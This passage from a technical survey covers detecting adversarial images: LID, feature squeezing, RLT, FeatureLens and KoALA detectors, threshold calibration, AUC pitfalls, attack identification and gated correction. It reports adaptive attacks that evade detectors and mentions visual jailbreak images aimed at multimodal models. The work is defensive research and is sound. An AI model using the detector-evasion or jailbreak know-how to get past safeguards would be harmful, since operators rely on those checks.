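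On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 99.94% against FGSM and 91.57% against DeepFool. It also flags unfamiliar clean inputs. With its weights tuned on FGSM and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 75.8% of house-number photographs. Lee and colleagues wanted this because they aimed to detect any abnormal input. But a gate that used this detector would send those photographs to the corrector, which can't help because no CIFAR-10 class is right for a house number.

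Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how an input's clean neighbours are spread around it in feature space. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, and in a solid about eight times. The rate of growth therefore indicates how many dimensions the neighbours fill. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r1 to rk of the k nearest neighbours:

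LID(x) = −1 / [average over i of log(ri / rk)].

LID is large when most neighbours are nearly as far away as the furthest one, because the ratios are then close to 1 and their logarithms are close to 0. Ma and colleagues expect attacked inputs to have a large LID, because a perturbation can push an image in directions where clean images do not vary.

The detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer by comparing the input with a random batch of 100 clean images. A logistic regression, a simple two-class model, combines the estimates across layers after training on clean, attacked and randomly noisy images. The noisy images are treated as harmless in training so that ordinary noise does not set off the detector. Each check requires computing 100 distances per layer, and the CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers by the paper's count.

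LID's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 98.94% against the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 82.38% against a one-step gradient attack, which is much weaker against the classifier. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found LID ineffective when the attacker had made the images on a different network. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tested LID on a 110-layer network and got an AUC of 56.33% against AutoAttack, barely better than guessing, even though LID's training had included that attack.

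Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that penalised high LID, and it failed on at least 95.7% of images. The attack was probably weak, since LID later did poorly even against attacks made without any knowledge of it.

### Predictions before and after a change

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares the classifier's prediction on an image with its prediction on a simplified copy. Reducing the colour depth removes small changes to many pixels, while median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value from its neighbourhood, removes large changes to a few. The score is the L1 distance between the two predictions. Simplification often changes the predicted class of an adversarial image but should not change that of a clean one.

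Comparing the classifier's predictions on an input and on simplified copies of it needs no trained detector, but each copy requires one more run of the classifier. Vacanti and Van Looveren's detector makes the same comparison, using an autoencoder's reconstruction as the copy.

Feature squeezing reached 99.74% accuracy against FGSM and JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels, on a test set that was half clean and half attacked. Its false alarm rate was therefore at most 0.52%. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports 98.80% against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. Much of the gap is probably because simplifying a small colour photograph may remove the details that identify its class, while handwritten digits lose little. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) quotes the 99.74% result, then defeats the detector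 with images that get the same label before and after squeezing.

### Inconsistency between layers

Yun and colleagues' detector, RLT, looks for a mismatch between the layers of a single classifier. They compared images before and after a change and measured how much the difference grew from one layer to the next. Across 12 combinations of data set and network, attacks caused abnormally large growth in at least one place for 87.51% of images. Harmless crops, flips and noise caused it for 3.57%. Under attack, the largest jump accounted for an average of 70% of the total growth.

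A working detector has no clean copy to compare with, so Yun and colleagues estimate the mismatch from one image. RLT combines two scores:

1. Recovery testing (RT) uses small networks that rebuild the features of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. If an attack has turned a panda into a "gibbon", the last features may resemble a gibbon's while earlier ones still fit a panda, so the rebuilt features are wrong.
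2. Logit-layer testing (LT) applies a few learned transformations to the image. Training on clean images has adjusted these transformations to change the features while leaving the prediction alone. A prediction that shifts a lot for a small change in features is suspicious.

For RT, let e be the list of squared reconstruction errors at n layers. Then

RT(x) = [log n − H(softmax(e))] · log(mean of e).

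H is entropy, which is highest when the errors are equal. The bracket is therefore large when the error is concentrated in a few layers, and the other factor depends on its average size. Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the logarithms finite, the other score is

LT(x) = average over transformations of log[H(p) · Δprediction / Δfeatures],

where p is the classifier's prediction on the original image, expressed as probabilities. H(p) raises the score when the classifier is unsure.

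RT and LT have different scales, so the detector converts each to a normal score: how many standard deviations from the mean a bell-curve value would be if it had the same rank among clean images. The final score is the sum of squares:

RLT(x) = RT_norm(x)² + LT_norm(x)².

An image whose RT exceeds that of 99% of clean images and whose LT exceeds that of 95% scores 2.33² + 1.64², or about 8.1. If RT and LT were independent on clean images, a 5% false alarm rate would need a threshold of about 6.0 and a 1% rate about 9.2, so only the 5% threshold would flag this image. Squaring makes unusually low values raise the score as well, so an attacker who pushes RT or LT too far down can also trigger the detector.

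RLT needs only clean images, but many of them. In the calibration study, Yun and colleagues used 40,000 to train the recovery networks and transformations, 5,000 to rank the scores and another 5,000 to set the threshold.

For ResNet-110, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the RLT detector has 2.59 million parameters, 1.49 times as many as the classifier. BEYOND, another detector that relies on a separate pretrained network, has 20.62 million. A smaller version of RLT, with about a quarter of the classifier's parameters, lost less than 0.3 points of AUC in one test. The transformations also require extra runs of the classifier, so the "minimal overhead" in the paper's subtitle is true mainly by comparison with other detectors.

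The detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 99.85% against FGSM and 95.95% against Square Attack. On a vision transformer trained for CIFAR-100, it fell to 88.18% against FGSM and 84.54% against PGD.

### What RLT's accuracy figures count

Yun and colleagues set the detection threshold for 5% false alarms and report 88.70% system clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.27% system accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Both figures are for a system that rejects flagged images. A clean image counts as right only if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector does not flag it. Under MagNet's rule, which they use for attacked images, an image counts as right if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it.

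The classifier alone gets 92.49% of clean images right, and rejection lowers this by 3.79 points. If exactly 5% of clean images were flagged, the classifier was right on about 76% of the flagged images. RLT, like many other detectors, tends to flag images that are already hard to classify.

Under PGD, the classifier alone gets 0% right, so the 99.27% is the share of images detected, none of which received a correct label. With a corrector that recovers half of them, a gated system's attacked accuracy would be about 49.6%. Its clean accuracy would be higher than 88.70%, because the corrector would label some flagged clean images correctly. If it got 60% of them right, clean accuracy would be 91.7%.

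The 99.27% comes from a grey-box attack. Yun and colleagues also ran an adaptive version of PGD that raised the classifier's loss while lowering the RLT score. It used approximate gradients where the detector's calculations would otherwise block the attack. At the same budget and false alarm rate, system accuracy fell to between 20.72% and 23.39%, depending on the weight given to evading the detector. These figures include only images the classifier originally got right, and they still count every flagged image as a success.

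Orthogonal-PGD, which tries to keep the two goals from interfering, lowered RLT's score to 33.70%. Both results might fall further under stronger attacks and restart strategies, which the authors leave to future work. RLT still did better than BEYOND, which scored 13.80% under Orthogonal-PGD.

Replacing the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one raised system accuracy under the adaptive PGD attack to at least 93.32%. This supports using the detector alongside a robust model, but the figure again counts rejections as well as correct labels. The system also scored 97.62% against an attack that sends 1,000 queries to the classifier. That attack does not try to evade the detector, so the result does not measure how well the system handles one that does.

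### Attacked examples or clean data only

Branch networks, Protego, LID and the full Mahalanobis detector learn from attacked images. They can detect faint traces that a general measure of unusualness would miss, but other attacks may not leave the same traces. In Yun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, LID's AUC against PGD was 98.09% when its training included PGD and 52.56% when it did not.

Feature squeezing and RLT do not need attacked images because they measure departures from normal behaviour, so they have no list of known attacks to go out of date. However, they depend on attacks looking abnormal by the chosen measure, and clean inputs can look abnormal too. LID partly addresses this problem by training on noisy images, which a detector fitted only on typical clean images does not do.

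The division is not exact, because designers may choose settings by looking at results on attacks. RLT requires choosing which layers RT and LT use, and Yun and colleagues call the choice with the best test AUC under attack "optimal". Using one shared setting instead lowered average AUC by only 0.83 to 1.33 points, so this tuning probably matters little here.

### Setting the threshold on clean inputs

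To set the threshold, the designer scores n clean inputs that played no part in fitting the detector, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the target false alarm rate. The gate flags anything with a higher score. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 1%, k is 991, which leaves nine calibration inputs above the threshold, assuming no ties.

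If future clean inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs, the false alarm rate will be at most α on average over possible calibration sets, though a particular set can give a higher rate. *PASA* (2024) sets thresholds for false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on validation images, then measures the actual rates on test images because they are unlikely to match the targets. With a 5% target, Yun and colleagues found that the false alarm rate had a standard deviation of 2.00 percentage points when they calibrated on 100 images and 0.25 points when they used 2,500.

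Strict thresholds require much more data. A 1% target needs at least 99 clean inputs, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. With fewer, k is larger than n and the rule never flags anything. Even with 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation at a 0.1% target is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the target. In the earlier example, half the flagged inputs would be real attacks at a rate of 0.09%. Setting that rate with reasonable precision would take tens of thousands of clean inputs.

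More data does not help if the clean inputs change after calibration. With RLT's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the actual rate stayed close to 5% after changes in brightness or contrast, but rose to 35.00% on images with added noise and 78.78% on pixelated ones. In the invented example, where correction lowers clean accuracy by 9 points, a gate that flagged 78.78% of clean images would lower it by 7.1 points, compared with 0.45 points at a 5% false-alarm rate.

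Recalibrating on the changed images brought all the false-alarm rates back to about 5%. But a higher threshold also lets more attacks through, and the results for these changes list only false alarms. A related analysis by Yun and colleagues shows the trade-off, though it uses clean copies that a working detector would not have. A threshold calibrated on flipped images caught 97.76% of attacks but flagged about 23% of cropped or noisy images. Calibrating on all three kinds of change cut false alarms to about 5% but also lowered detection to 88.41%.

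### AUC and strict false alarm rates

AUC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, so it averages the detection rate over every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%. A gate limited to 1% false alarms uses only the first hundredth of that range. A detector that caught no adversarial inputs in that hundredth and all of them beyond it would have an AUC of 99% and be useless for the gate.

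The lowest detection rate compatible with a given AUC at false alarm rate q is

t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/q,

or zero if the right side is negative. An AUC of 99.9% guarantees at least 90% detection at 1% false alarms but nothing at 0.1%. AUC also takes no account of how rare attacks are, and *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) already warned that it is not ideal when clean and attacked inputs occur at very different rates.

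A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at a fixed detection or false alarm rate. *MEAD* (2022), which evaluates detectors against several attacks at once, reports an AUC of 88.0% alongside a false alarm rate of 58.1% at 95% detection. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a detector with an AUC of 0.89 caught less than 20% of machine-written text at a 1% false alarm rate.

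When attacks are rare, even a detector with a nearly perfect AUC may flag many more clean inputs than attacked ones. The image detector in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) has an AUC of about 99.7% or more, and on MNIST it detected every attacked image while flagging 1.9% of clean ones. If one input in a thousand were an attack, it would flag about 19 clean images for each attacked one.

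Detection rate and AUC are also easy to confuse. The introduction to Lee and colleagues' paper says that 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner images were caught at a 5% false alarm rate, but the results table lists 95.84% as the AUC. A detector with that AUC could catch as few as about 17% of the images at a 5% false alarm rate.

Yun and colleagues report an AUC of 99.99% for RLT against AutoAttack. That would imply a detection rate of at least 99.8% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but another of their tables gives 88.86%. Both results are for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-110, and the paper lists the same attack budget for each, so either the tests differed in some other way or one of the figures is wrong.

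The FGSM results are more useful for designing a gate because they give the detection rate at each false alarm rate. The accuracies in the table use the same counting rules as before.

| False alarm rate | FGSM images detected | System clean accuracy | System accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.67% | 91.77% | 71.43% |
| 5% | 86.79% | 88.53% | 91.54% |
| 10% | 95.42% | 84.60% | 97.26% |
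| 25% | 99.34% | 71.66% | 99.63% |

Joining the published points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 97%. At a 1% false alarm rate, however, the detector misses 42% of the attacked images, so a corrector that runs only on flagged images would skip them.

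## How well detectors separate kinds of attack

A detector can catch nearly every image made with one attack and miss most images made with another. A detector that switches on a correction step may therefore need up to three abilities. The first is telling attacked inputs from clean ones when the attacks match those used in training. The second is doing so for attacks missing from the training data, usually called transfer. The third, needed when a system has several correctors, is identifying the attack family so the system can choose a suitable corrector. Papers often cite a high score for one ability as evidence of another.

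*NeuroTrace* (2026) tests separately whether a detector can handle several attacks it was trained on and whether it transfers to attacks it was not. For the first test, it trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them. It does not call this "attack-agnostic" detection, because the detector has already seen examples of every attack. For the second, it trains on white-box attacks and tests on black-box ones, then does the reverse. Detectors that learn from attacked images need this transfer test because their performance depends strongly on which attacks produced the training data, as Krakover et al. (2026) point out in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*.

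### FeatureLens

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses no information from inside the classifier. It computes 51 numbers from the image. Nine describe the image's frequency spectrum, such as how much of its energy lies in fine detail. Another 39 describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images. A small model then classifies the image as adversarial or not. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

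They tested FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. On the attack used in training, accuracy ranged from 97.80% to 99.85%. Half the test images were clean, so the false alarm rate was at most 4.4% for the worst combination and 0.3% for the best. The table shows the results for attacks not used in training, with figures for the training attack in brackets.

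| Model | Training attack | Accuracy on PGD | Accuracy on Carlini-Wagner | Accuracy on DAmageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | PGD | (98.10%) | 98.00% | 97.00% |
| SVM | Carlini-Wagner | 98.35% | (98.40%) | 88.79% |
| Neural network | PGD | (99.40%) | 95.75% | 90.43% |
| Neural network | Carlini-Wagner | 99.30% | (99.50%) | 86.17% |
| XGBoost | PGD | (99.85%) | 91.60% | 91.88% |
| XGBoost | Carlini-Wagner | 99.35% | (99.70%) | 89.84% |

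Detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner lost almost no accuracy when tested on PGD, but two of the three models lost several points when trained on PGD and tested on Carlini-Wagner. XGBoost was the most accurate on the attack it was trained on and lost the most going from PGD to Carlini-Wagner, probably because a more flexible model fits the details of one attack more closely.

Much of the loss in accuracy comes from the threshold. XGBoost trained on PGD had an accuracy of only 91.60% on Carlini-Wagner images but an AUC of 99.80%. By the bound given earlier, that AUC guarantees that some threshold catches at least 96% of the attacked images at a 5% false alarm rate. The detector still ranked attacked images above clean ones, but many attacked images scored below the cut-off learned from PGD. In an extreme case from *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural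 Networks* (2021), a detector trained on FGSM classified nearly every weak PGD image as clean at the usual threshold of 0.5, while a threshold of 0.001 would have given over 99% accuracy. Setting the gate's threshold on clean inputs avoids much of this problem.

The main text of the FeatureLens study gives no perturbation budget for FGSM or PGD. Yang and colleagues write that they reserved DAmageNet for testing, but their results include detectors trained on it. Their theoretical argument is weak because it shows only that a linear rule built from a clean image and its attacked version can separate that pair. It doesn't show that one rule can separate all clean images from all attacked ones.

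### Transfer on faces, photographs and scans

In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained each detector on one attack and tested it on eight. They adapted CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to detect attacked photographs of faces. The table gives the accuracy for four of the attacks. TI-FGSM is a variant of FGSM designed to work on classifiers the attacker has not seen, and TIPIM is an attack on face recognition.

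| Training attack | FGSM | PGD | TI-FGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.95% | 99.80% | 98.39% | 94.47% |
| PGD | 99.84% | 99.82% | 99.23% | 96.51% |
| TI-FGSM | 98.45% | 98.33% | 99.78% | 99.09% |
| TIPIM | 98.84% | 98.13% | 99.34% | 99.50% |

The accuracies look high partly because most of the test images were attacked. Zhang and colleagues also report macro-F1, which weights the clean and attacked classes equally, and their accuracy and macro-F1 figures are consistent only if about 7% of the test images were clean. A detector that flagged every image would then have scored about 93% accuracy. The FGSM-trained detector did much better than that. Its 99.95% accuracy on FGSM implies a false alarm rate of at most about 0.7%, and its 94.47% on TIPIM implies that it missed about 6% of those attacked images.

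These excellent figures may overstate how well the detector would work as a gate. The clean training images came from the CelebA data set and the attacked ones from CelebA-HQ, a reprocessed version of it, so the detector may have learned to tell the two data sets apart. That would help it on every attack in the table but be useless in a deployed system.

*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) reports a more useful test because it limits false alarms. The detectors were trained only on FGM, a one-step gradient attack, and tested on other attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The paper's detector caught more than 90% of successful attacks in most cases, with a false alarm rate always below 10%. That rate is acceptable for a gate if correcting a clean input does little harm. The detector's accuracy was up to 19 percentage points higher than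 that of the Mahalanobis detector. Another baseline worked only on BIM and a version of PGD, both closely related to FGM.

Other studies report smaller losses. In *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020), a detector with thresholds set on FGSM scored 99% against FGSM and 95% against PGD on MNIST. On faces, the score fell from 90% to almost 85%. *ML-LOO* (2019) reports that several detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner images could all detect other attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper's own detector had its largest advantage at low false alarm rates, at which a gate has to operate.

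*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) reports that, on medical scans, detectors trained on FGSM or PGD had an AUC of 100% on the other attacks tested. This probably has more to do with the scans than with the detectors, since several different methods detected attacks on the scans almost perfectly. The result may well not hold for ordinary photographs, where LID did little better than guessing against PGD when it had not been trained on PGD.

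### Faint attacks and fixed budgets

FGSM changes every image by the maximum allowed amount, even if a much smaller change would have caused a misclassification. PGD can distribute its changes less evenly, but it also keeps raising the classifier's loss after the answer is wrong. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool keep the change as small as they can, so its size varies from image to image, and the attacked image usually ends up just across the decision boundary.

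The difference in size is large. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072, values. If FGSM moves each one by 8/255, the perturbation's L2 size is

(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74,

ignoring values clipped at black or white. Carlini and Wagner needed a mean L2 distance of only 0.30 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, about a sixth as much. A detector that measures the image itself has much less to find.

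An adversarial image just across a decision boundary can still be detected, because a small disturbance, or a second classifier with slightly different boundaries, may restore the original prediction. The detector in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) compares the outputs of an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. It did worse than Lee and colleagues' method against FGSM with perturbations of up to 8/255, but better against the other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner. The researchers attribute the weaker FGSM result to the attack often failing to fool the ordinary classifier, which leaves the two outputs similar.

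Missing a failed attack does no harm in a gated system, because the unmodified model already gives the right answer. The detection rate on successful attacks is therefore a better measure of a gate's performance than the rate on all attacked inputs.

Fixed-budget attacks become harder to detect as the budget, ε, shrinks. FGSM's L2 size is proportional to ε, and on CIFAR-10 it reaches 0.30 at a budget of about 1.4/255. Yang and colleagues tested FeatureLens at different budgets on visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a model that reads both text and images obey harmful requests. Accuracy fell from 98.20% with no limit on the perturbation to 94.83% at 64/255, 92.41% at 32/255 and 86.82% at 16/255. Even the smallest of these budgets is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the results don't show how well FeatureLens would detect jailbreaks with very faint perturbations.

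The asymmetry in the FeatureLens table fits this account. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* reports that, among versions of the same attack algorithm, detectors typically generalize only to versions stronger than the one they were trained on. A detector that has learned to find faint traces can usually find obvious ones. So if a designer can train a detector on only one attack, the faintest one that still fools the classifier seems the best choice.

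### KoALA

Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, take a different approach to covering several attack families. Their detector learns only from clean images and classifies each input in two ways. It works as follows:

1. An encoder, the part of the classifier before its final layer, turns the image into a list of positive numbers p that add up to 1. Each class has a prototype c in the same format, such as the average of its training images.
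2. The KL prediction is the class with the smallest KL divergence, KL(c‖p) = sum over i of c_i · log(c_i / p_i).
3. The L0 prediction is the class with the fewest coordinates where |c_i − p_i| is greater than τ times the average gap between c and p. The default τ is 0.75.
4. If both predictions name the same class, that class is the answer. If they differ, the detector flags the input and gives no answer.

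A gated system could send the flagged inputs to a corrector. With a ResNet-18 classifier, the detector raised the time for a batch of 128 images only from 0.27 to 0.32 seconds.

Li and Shoukry describe KL divergence as sensitive to dense, low-amplitude changes and the L0 count as sensitive to sparse, large ones. "Sparse" refers here to coordinates of the embedding (the list p), not pixels. Their proof suggests a somewhat different explanation. A large change to a few coordinates can flip the KL prediction but hardly affects a count over hundreds of coordinates. Flipping the L0 prediction requires moving many coordinates, which uses up the attacker's budget. In one caption, they also describe sparse attacks as changing the KL prediction and dense attacks as changing the L0 prediction. The detector works in either case because any disagreement between the two predictions raises the flag.

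The theorem gives conditions under which no attack can move both predictions to the same wrong class:

- The embedding and the prototypes contain only positive numbers that add up to 1.
- The attack changes the embedding by at most ε in L2 distance.
- No coordinate changes by more than 3/16 of its clean value.
- On the clean image, both predictions are right.
- In at least one coordinate, the prototypes of the true class and the attacker's class differ by more than a threshold that depends on ε.

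To flip the KL prediction, the change δ has to satisfy

sum over i of (ĉ_i − c*_i) · δ_i / p*_i > KL(ĉ‖p*) − KL(c*‖p*),

where p* is the clean embedding, c* the true class's prototype and ĉ the wrong one's. The right side is the clean image's safety margin. To flip the L0 prediction, the attack also has to move a minimum number of coordinates by a minimum amount each. If the prototypes are far enough apart, Li and Shoukry argue, some τ exists for which an attack that pays for those moves has too little budget left to overcome the margin.

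The guarantee covers only attacks that make a limited change to the embedding, whereas an attacker's budget usually limits the change to pixels. It also requires a suitable τ to exist, but the working detector uses a fixed one. The 3/16 limit excludes large changes to single coordinates, which are among the changes the L0 count is meant to detect. In Li and Shoukry's plot of one attack, a few coordinates change by more than 75%. If that is relative to their clean values, the theorem does not cover the attack. A deployed system also cannot check whether the guarantee applies, because the check requires the clean image's embedding and true class.

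Li and Shoukry divided 5,000 test images by whether they met the conditions, then attacked them with PGD. In the table, an attack counts as "handled" if the detector flagged the image or the system still classified it correctly.

| Model, data and L-infinity budget | Images meeting the conditions | Attacks handled, conditions met | Attacks handled, conditions not met | Clean images flagged or misclassified, conditions not met |
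|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3,345 | 100% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 2,967 | 100% | 45.2% | 12.8% |
| CLIP, Tiny-ImageNet, 2/255 | 510 | 100% | 83.8% | 49.1% |
| CLIP, Tiny-ImageNet, 4/255 | 556 | 100% | 80.0% | 49.6% |

There were no errors on clean images that met the theorem's conditions either, but the conditions already require both predictions to be right on those images. On CIFAR-10, the detector handled fewer than half the attacks on images that did not meet the conditions. With CLIP, about nine in ten images did not meet them, and nearly half of those got no answer or a wrong one even before an attack.

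The recall of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 in the abstract is for KoALA+, a variant that adds a distinct code for each class to the embedding and uses a third measure of similarity. That recall also counts attacked images that the system classified correctly without flagging them. In a separate comparison by Li and Shoukry at 2/255, KoALA+ flagged 71.26% of images under PGD, 73.54% under FGSM and 68.78% under Carlini-Wagner. Its clean accuracy was 87.00%, compared with 95.16% for the ordinary ResNet-18.

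Different tables list plain KoALA's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 94.78%, 85.04% and 74.48%, with no explanation for the gap, so it is unclear how much accuracy it loses on clean inputs. All the tests used L-infinity attacks. An attack that changes only a few pixels would test the claim about complementary measures more directly.

### Naming the attack

Identifying the family is useful only if different families need different correctors. Let s be the share of flagged attacks whose family the system names correctly. Suppose the right specialised corrector recovers the correct answer with probability m, the wrong one with probability w, and a single general corrector with probability g. Choosing between specialised correctors is better than always using the general one when

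s > (g − w)/(m − w).

If m is 60%, w is 30% and g is 50%, the system has to identify the attack family correctly more than two-thirds of the time.

Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *PRAT*, tried to identify which attack had produced each of more than 180,000 altered ImageNet images. The images came from 13 attacks on three classifiers, with L-infinity budgets from 1 to 16 brightness steps or L2 budgets from 1 to 10. Their system estimates the clean image, subtracts it from the attacked image to get a rough estimate of the perturbation, and gives both the perturbation estimate and the attacked image to a classifier. It identified the exact attack 80.14% of the time and the attack family 84.72% of the time. An ordinary network that received only the attacked image scored 73.20% and 84.21%, so estimating the perturbation helped identify the exact attack but made little difference to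 identifying the family.

Most of the confusion was among DeepFool, NewtonFool and Carlini-Wagner, which all make nearly invisible changes tailored to the image. Mistaking one for another may not matter for a gate, since the same corrector might well suit all three. Larger perturbations were easier to identify. Accuracy on FGSM was 74.9% when each pixel could change by up to 2 brightness steps and 94.5% when it could change by up to 16.

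In the example above, 84.72% is enough to justify specialised correctors. But when Ambati and colleagues tested attacks missing from training, the system identified the right family only 57.2% of the time, which is not enough. The attack families they used also suit correctors poorly, because they are based mainly on what the attacker can observe, such as gradients or only the final decision, while the right correction depends on whether the changes are dense, sparse or confined to a patch.

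Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, show that attacks can be identified much more accurately when the perturbation can be recovered. They trained networks to recognise 17 combinations of attack and budget on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks were 99.4% accurate when given the true perturbation, but only 54.84% accurate when given the attacked image alone. To estimate the perturbation without a clean copy, Nicholson and Emanuele compressed the attacked image with JPEG and subtracted the result from the attacked image. Networks given this estimate were 85.05% accurate. The smallest budgets caused the most errors. When four PGD settings with small L2 budgets were added, accuracy fell to 72.11% with estimated perturbations, compared with 97.18% with true ones.

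The confusion also depends on the type of data. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a classifier trained to identify attacks on network-intrusion detectors separated DeepFool, FGSM, PGD and the query-based attack ZOO almost perfectly. JSMA, two versions of Carlini-Wagner and another query-based attack were harder to tell apart, with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95. The researchers warn that the test covered only attacks from the training set.

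*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) reports that a classifier could use the trace to identify both the attack algorithm and the model the attacker had used to make the images. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks differ in which parts of the image and the network they target. This is some reason to expect different correctors to suit different attacks, particularly correctors that change internal activations.

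*ReLATE+* (2025) uses attack identification to choose a classifier for time series, such as sensor readings. After detecting an attack, the system sorts it into one of two groups, which determines the choice. One group contains FGSM, BIM and similar gradient attacks; the other includes DeepFool, a decision-boundary attack and an attack that makes sparse changes. Two broad groups are easier to recognise than 13 separate attacks, and a gate needs no more groups than it has correctors to choose from.

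### Clean inputs that look attacked

Detectors can also mistake harmless changes for attacks, as RLT did when noise raised its false alarm rate from 5% to 35%. If one clean input in ten were noisy and the rest were like the calibration images, RLT's overall false alarm rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35%, or 8%. But someone whose camera always produces noisy pictures would have about a third of them flagged.

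The main experiments on FeatureLens and KoALA include no clean images with added noise, blur or compression. FeatureLens seems likely to have trouble with such images because its most influential features include the share of energy at middle frequencies and the spread of energy across the spectrum. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so both shift these features. KoALA might flag a blurred image if the blur moved the embedding towards the boundary between two classes, where KoALA's two predictions can easily differ.

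Some image changes can be either ordinary corruption or an attack, depending on intent. Ambati and colleagues include random noise, blur and reduced contrast among their 13 attacks because an attacker can increase them until the classifier fails. Their system recognised these changes almost every time, which suggests that a gate could treat ordinary corruption as a separate category. It could send corrupted images to the unmodified model, or to a simple denoiser if the model is known to handle them badly. An attacker could try to exploit this by adding noise to an adversarial image so that the gate classifies it as ordinary corruption.

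JPEG compression also complicates detection because it removes part of the perturbation, which is why Nicholson and Emanuele could use it to estimate perturbations. If a website compresses every upload before the detector receives it, the compression removes some of the attack's trace and perhaps some of its effect on the classifier. Detection rates measured on uncompressed images may then be too high. The designer should calibrate and test the detector on images compressed the same way.

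Unfamiliar data causes false alarms even when the pictures are sharp, as with the house-number photographs that the Mahalanobis detector flagged. *UNICAD* (Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, 2024) treats detecting unfamiliar classes as a separate task from detecting attacks. Its system for CIFAR-10 does both, and uses a denoising autoencoder to recover from the attacks.

If the classes are familiar and only the source of the images has changed, a small clean sample may be enough to recalibrate the detector. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) trained a detector on TinyImageNet and moved it to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 200 clean images from the new data set to learn the normal range of scores. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was about the same as that of detectors trained for that data set. But 200 images are too few to set a strict threshold, because at a target of 1%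 false alarms the calibration rule leaves only one image above it.

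## Hard switches that correct only flagged inputs

Testing whether a hard switch preserves clean accuracy, and how much protection it loses, takes three runs of one classifier on the same clean and attacked images: one with no defence, one with every image corrected, and one with the gate on, so that only flagged images are corrected. None of the three systems examined most closely here has results for all three runs, and only one has a clear figure for clean accuracy with the gate on, which matters most.

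### An autoencoder that matches predictions

Vacanti and Van Looveren use one autoencoder for both the detector's score and the corrected label, so everything depends on how it learns to rebuild images. Its training minimises

average over clean images x of KL(M(x) ‖ M(AE(x))),

where AE(x) is the rebuilt image, M gives the classifier's probability for each class, and KL is the same divergence that KoALA uses. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and training needs neither attacked images nor class labels.

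The KL divergence for a single image is also the detector's score. Suppose the classifier gives a clean picture 95% for panda and 5% for gibbon, and gives the rebuilt copy 90% and 10%. The score is 0.95 · log(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.10), or about 0.02. If an attack makes the classifier give the picture 95% for gibbon but the rebuilt copy still gets 90% for panda, the score is about 2.0.

MagNet's autoencoders were trained to reproduce pixels, but Vacanti and Van Looveren argue that a faithful copy of an attacked image may also include the perturbation. Their loss does not reward resemblance, so the copy can differ greatly from the original, as long as the classifier gives both the same probabilities. Some copies look like noise to a person. A perturbation tuned to the original image then loses its effect because the decision boundaries around the copy are different.

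On CIFAR-10, the defended classifier was a ResNet-56 with 93.15% accuracy on unattacked images. The table shows its accuracy under grey-box attacks. The last column is for a version of the autoencoder that also matches predictions made from one of the classifier's hidden layers.

| Attack | No defence | Autoencoder trained on pixel error | Autoencoder trained on predictions | Predictions and hidden layer |
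|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.00% | 16.50% | 80.48% | 81.53% |
| SLIDE | 0.00% | 16.59% | 81.59% | 83.60% |
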